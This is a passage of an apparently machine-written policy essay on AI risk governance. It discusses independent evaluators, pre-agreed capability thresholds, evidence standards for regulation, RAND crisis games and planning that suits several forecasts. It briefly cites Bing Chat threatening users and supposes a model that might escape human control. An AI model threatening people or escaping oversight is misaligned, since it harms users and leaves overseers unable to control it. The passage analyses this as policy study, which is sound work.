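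Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

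The companies still choose their own evaluators. People quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said the companies also sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that it let evaluators it had already worked with decide what to publish, but reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. But if a company can remove bad findings, a reassuring report is weak evidence of safety.

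Commercial ties create a similar problem. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators' access also depends on staff feeling free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

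Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This would make selective publication easier to notice. If a company claimed that its monitoring covered all its agents and the evaluator published no verdict on that claim, an official would know to ask about it.

### A threshold written out in full

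A good test still leaves officials free to decide afterwards that the result was not serious enough. A threshold agreed in advance removes some of that freedom. Here is an invented example, based on Zero Energy:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Measure | Successes in ten attempts on a new range as hard as Zero Energy, with safeguards off and up to $500 per attempt |
| Level | Three or more successes |
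| Evaluator | UK AISI, with CAISI checking the records |
| Action | The developer limits the model's full cyber abilities to vetted defenders, and the government warns operators of critical networks |
| Deadline | Seven days after the result, with a review after 90 days |

Anyone who thinks the range is unrealistic has to object before knowing which company's model will fail. The action also has to be specific enough for both sides to tell whether it was taken. If it were only "appropriate safeguards", for example, they would still have to argue later about which safeguards were appropriate.

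Chance will still affect the result. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run would reach this level in about 95 percent of tests, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time would do so in 7 percent. More attempts would reduce both kinds of error, and ten more would add only $1,680 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Extra attempts would help much less with a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time, because that rate is exactly at the threshold.

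The terms should also specify which version of a model the evaluator tests. UK AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. If the threshold had been five, only the newer version would have triggered the agreed action. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time, but the newer version was probably better because it also finished a range that no model had completed before.

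Thresholds also go out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), recommends a way to update both the levels and the measures. That is sensible, since models solved Zero Energy the first time UK AISI used it. But a company or government that can revise a threshold can also loosen it when a result is inconvenient. Allowing changes only between tests, and requiring published reasons, would make that harder.

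### What developers and governments have promised

Developers already have thresholds of a kind. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks, most of them voluntary, in 2025. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold. Its advance commitment seems to have led the company to act despite uncertainty, but the action was to release the model with more safeguards, a much smaller sacrifice than withholding it.

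Such commitments can easily become conditional when companies revise them. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework to allow weaker requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable in a competitive industry, but it means the least careful company can affect what the others do.

In 2026 OpenAI's agreements did not match Altman's earlier pledge on evaluators. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge. The pledge concerned access, not a model's abilities, but it had the same flaw as a vague threshold, because "employee-level access" can mean very different things and Altman had set no date. Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Mythos was a stronger measure, but outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether a rule required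 it or managers chose it after seeing the results.

Governments have promised less about their own conduct. The framework for reviews under Trump's June order is secret, and the White House accord sets no capability threshold. The NCSC responded to Zero Energy by advising British organisations on steps such as fixing security flaws within hours. None of these publicly commits a government to a particular action at a particular test result. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions are turning safety practices into law, but a law that binds developers can still leave officials free to ignore what developers report.

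Officials have some good reasons to avoid binding themselves. A test might be faulty, or a rival country might release an equally capable model the day before. An intermediate option is to publish a threshold under which the government must either act by the deadline or explain in writing why it has not. This would preserve discretion, and the explanation would show whether officials doubted the test or thought the drawbacks of acting were too great.

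### How much evidence to require

Any threshold depends on how much evidence someone thinks a government needs before it acts. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

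People who favour waiting make different arguments. The venture capitalist Martin Casado wants governments to know the marginal risk first, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from AGI are meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against. Seventeen scholars, led by Rishi Bommasani, argued in 2024 that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of risk. This last argument fits the threshold formula well, since a policy that is costly and hard to reverse should require a higher probability of danger.

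Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users, and Microsoft never published a report on why. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent, such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* after nine successful missions. They also show that tobacco and fossil fuel interests long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

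The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels is the weakest argument Casper and colleagues make. Those cases are famous because the dangers were real, and honest sceptics would also have asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be imaginary. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen scholars had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties are a reason to check the scholars' reasoning more carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

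Their practical proposal is more persuasive. They want governments to start with rules that make it easier to identify and study risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules. The proposal is closer to the opposing view than the argument suggests. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommends policies that generate evidence and accepts modelling and simulation, as well as observed harm, as evidence.

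These policies matter because waiting for another test can reduce the expected loss from a decision. The official in the earlier example thinks there is a 31 percent chance of danger and that a miss would cause a loss of 3C, where C is the loss from needless action. If she has to decide now, she should act, at an expected loss of 0.69C. If she can first order another independent test as accurate as the agency's report, and acts only if it also finds danger, her expected loss falls to 0.32C, because she would avoid four out of five needless actions and still catch four out of five real dangers. This advantage disappears if a real danger has an even chance of striking before the result arrives.

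Waiting is therefore a good choice when a test is under way and will finish soon, but an official gains nothing by waiting if nobody is collecting the evidence. Zero Energy runs took hours or days, but the range took five months to build, so a government has to fund the next range well before it needs the answer.

### Crisis exercises and demonstrations

Exercises let officials practise responding to an AI crisis before one happens. RAND's "Day After AGI" games simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council. A player acting as the national security adviser leads the discussion. In each game, players face an urgent crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

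Rich Girven of RAND writes that by October 2025, RAND's team had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 hours of players' time. At two hours each, the sessions averaged about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four of these sessions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of ten, in which 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists had to respond to a pandemic that followed the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Players consistently favoured more medical countermeasures, better threat detection and partnerships with companies, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly. The games also suggested that containing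 advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible. The scenario may have encouraged that conclusion, since it assumed that AI had already produced a dangerous virus.

These decisions show what players would do if the scenario came true, but not how likely it is, because a designer could write a gripping story about an AI-made virus whether or not one was feasible. The story's likelihood ratio is close to one, so an official who leaves thinking such a pandemic is more likely has probably mistaken its vividness for evidence. Yarhi-Milo's research on selective attention suggests that leaders are prone to this mistake.

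An exercise can still give an official good reason to change her mind about what to do. She might discover that no agency has the authority to shut down a data centre, or that vaccines would arrive months too late. Either discovery would raise her estimate of the loss from missing a real threat and so lower her action threshold, even if her estimate of the threat's probability stayed the same.

The numbers of sessions and players can't show whether anyone's views changed. RAND could find out by asking invited officials for their probabilities and thresholds, randomly choosing half to play first, and asking everyone again some months later. Separate questions about the danger and the response would show whether the game had frightened players or taught them something about their options.

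In a live demonstration, unlike a game, the model really does what the audience sees. Its value as evidence depends on how many failed attempts the demonstrators leave out. Suppose one model can break into a network in 30 percent of attempts and another in 5 percent. Given ten private attempts, the stronger model has a 97 percent chance of producing at least one success to record, and the weaker one has a 40 percent chance. A recorded success therefore favours the stronger model by a likelihood ratio of only 2.4. If the demonstrators instead announce a single attempt and perform it in front of officials, a success has a ratio of 6, although the recording could easily be more dramatic.

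### Plans that suit several forecasts

Officials may never agree on when, or whether, AI will become dangerous. RAND's Chorev and Predd argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) that officials should prepare whether they are "bullish or bearish" about it. They point to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind those events but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes.

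About 80 people from government, industry and research reached a similar conclusion at a meeting in the US Capitol in September 2025. Their forecasts for AGI differed widely, but they broadly agreed on the value of "no-regrets" steps, which would be useful across many possible futures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists options including independent government testing, war games and agreed signs of dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute funded the work and co-organised the meeting, so the group may have been more worried about AI than most officials.

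Suppose a disaster would cost 200 units. A preparation that costs 1 unit and would halve the damage is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 1 percent. A pause that costs 40 units and would prevent the disaster is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20 percent. Officials who put the probability at 2, 10 and 50 percent can all support the preparation, though only the last would support the pause. The first two can support the preparation without accepting the third official's forecast or trusting her sources.

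The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy included patching quickly, protecting administrators' accounts and keeping tested backups. These measures also help against human attackers, so a company that thinks UK AISI exaggerated the result still has good reason to follow the advice.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends that Washington draft plans for particular AI emergencies now, so that officials can act faster if one occurs. It also calls for a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary cooperation fails. An official who expects voluntary cooperation to succeed could agree to draft such a plan, since drafting commits her to very little. But she might refuse if she thought that having a rule already drafted would tempt a later government to use it. David Sacks similarly feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory.

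"No-regrets" is therefore too strong a name. Testers, plans and exercises cost money and take up senior officials' time, and a new coordination centre, which the Federation of American Scientists also lists, could outlast the problem it was meant to solve. Planning across forecasts also helps little with decisions where every effective option is expensive. An official deciding whether to stop the training of a model that might escape human control still has to estimate how likely it is to escape.
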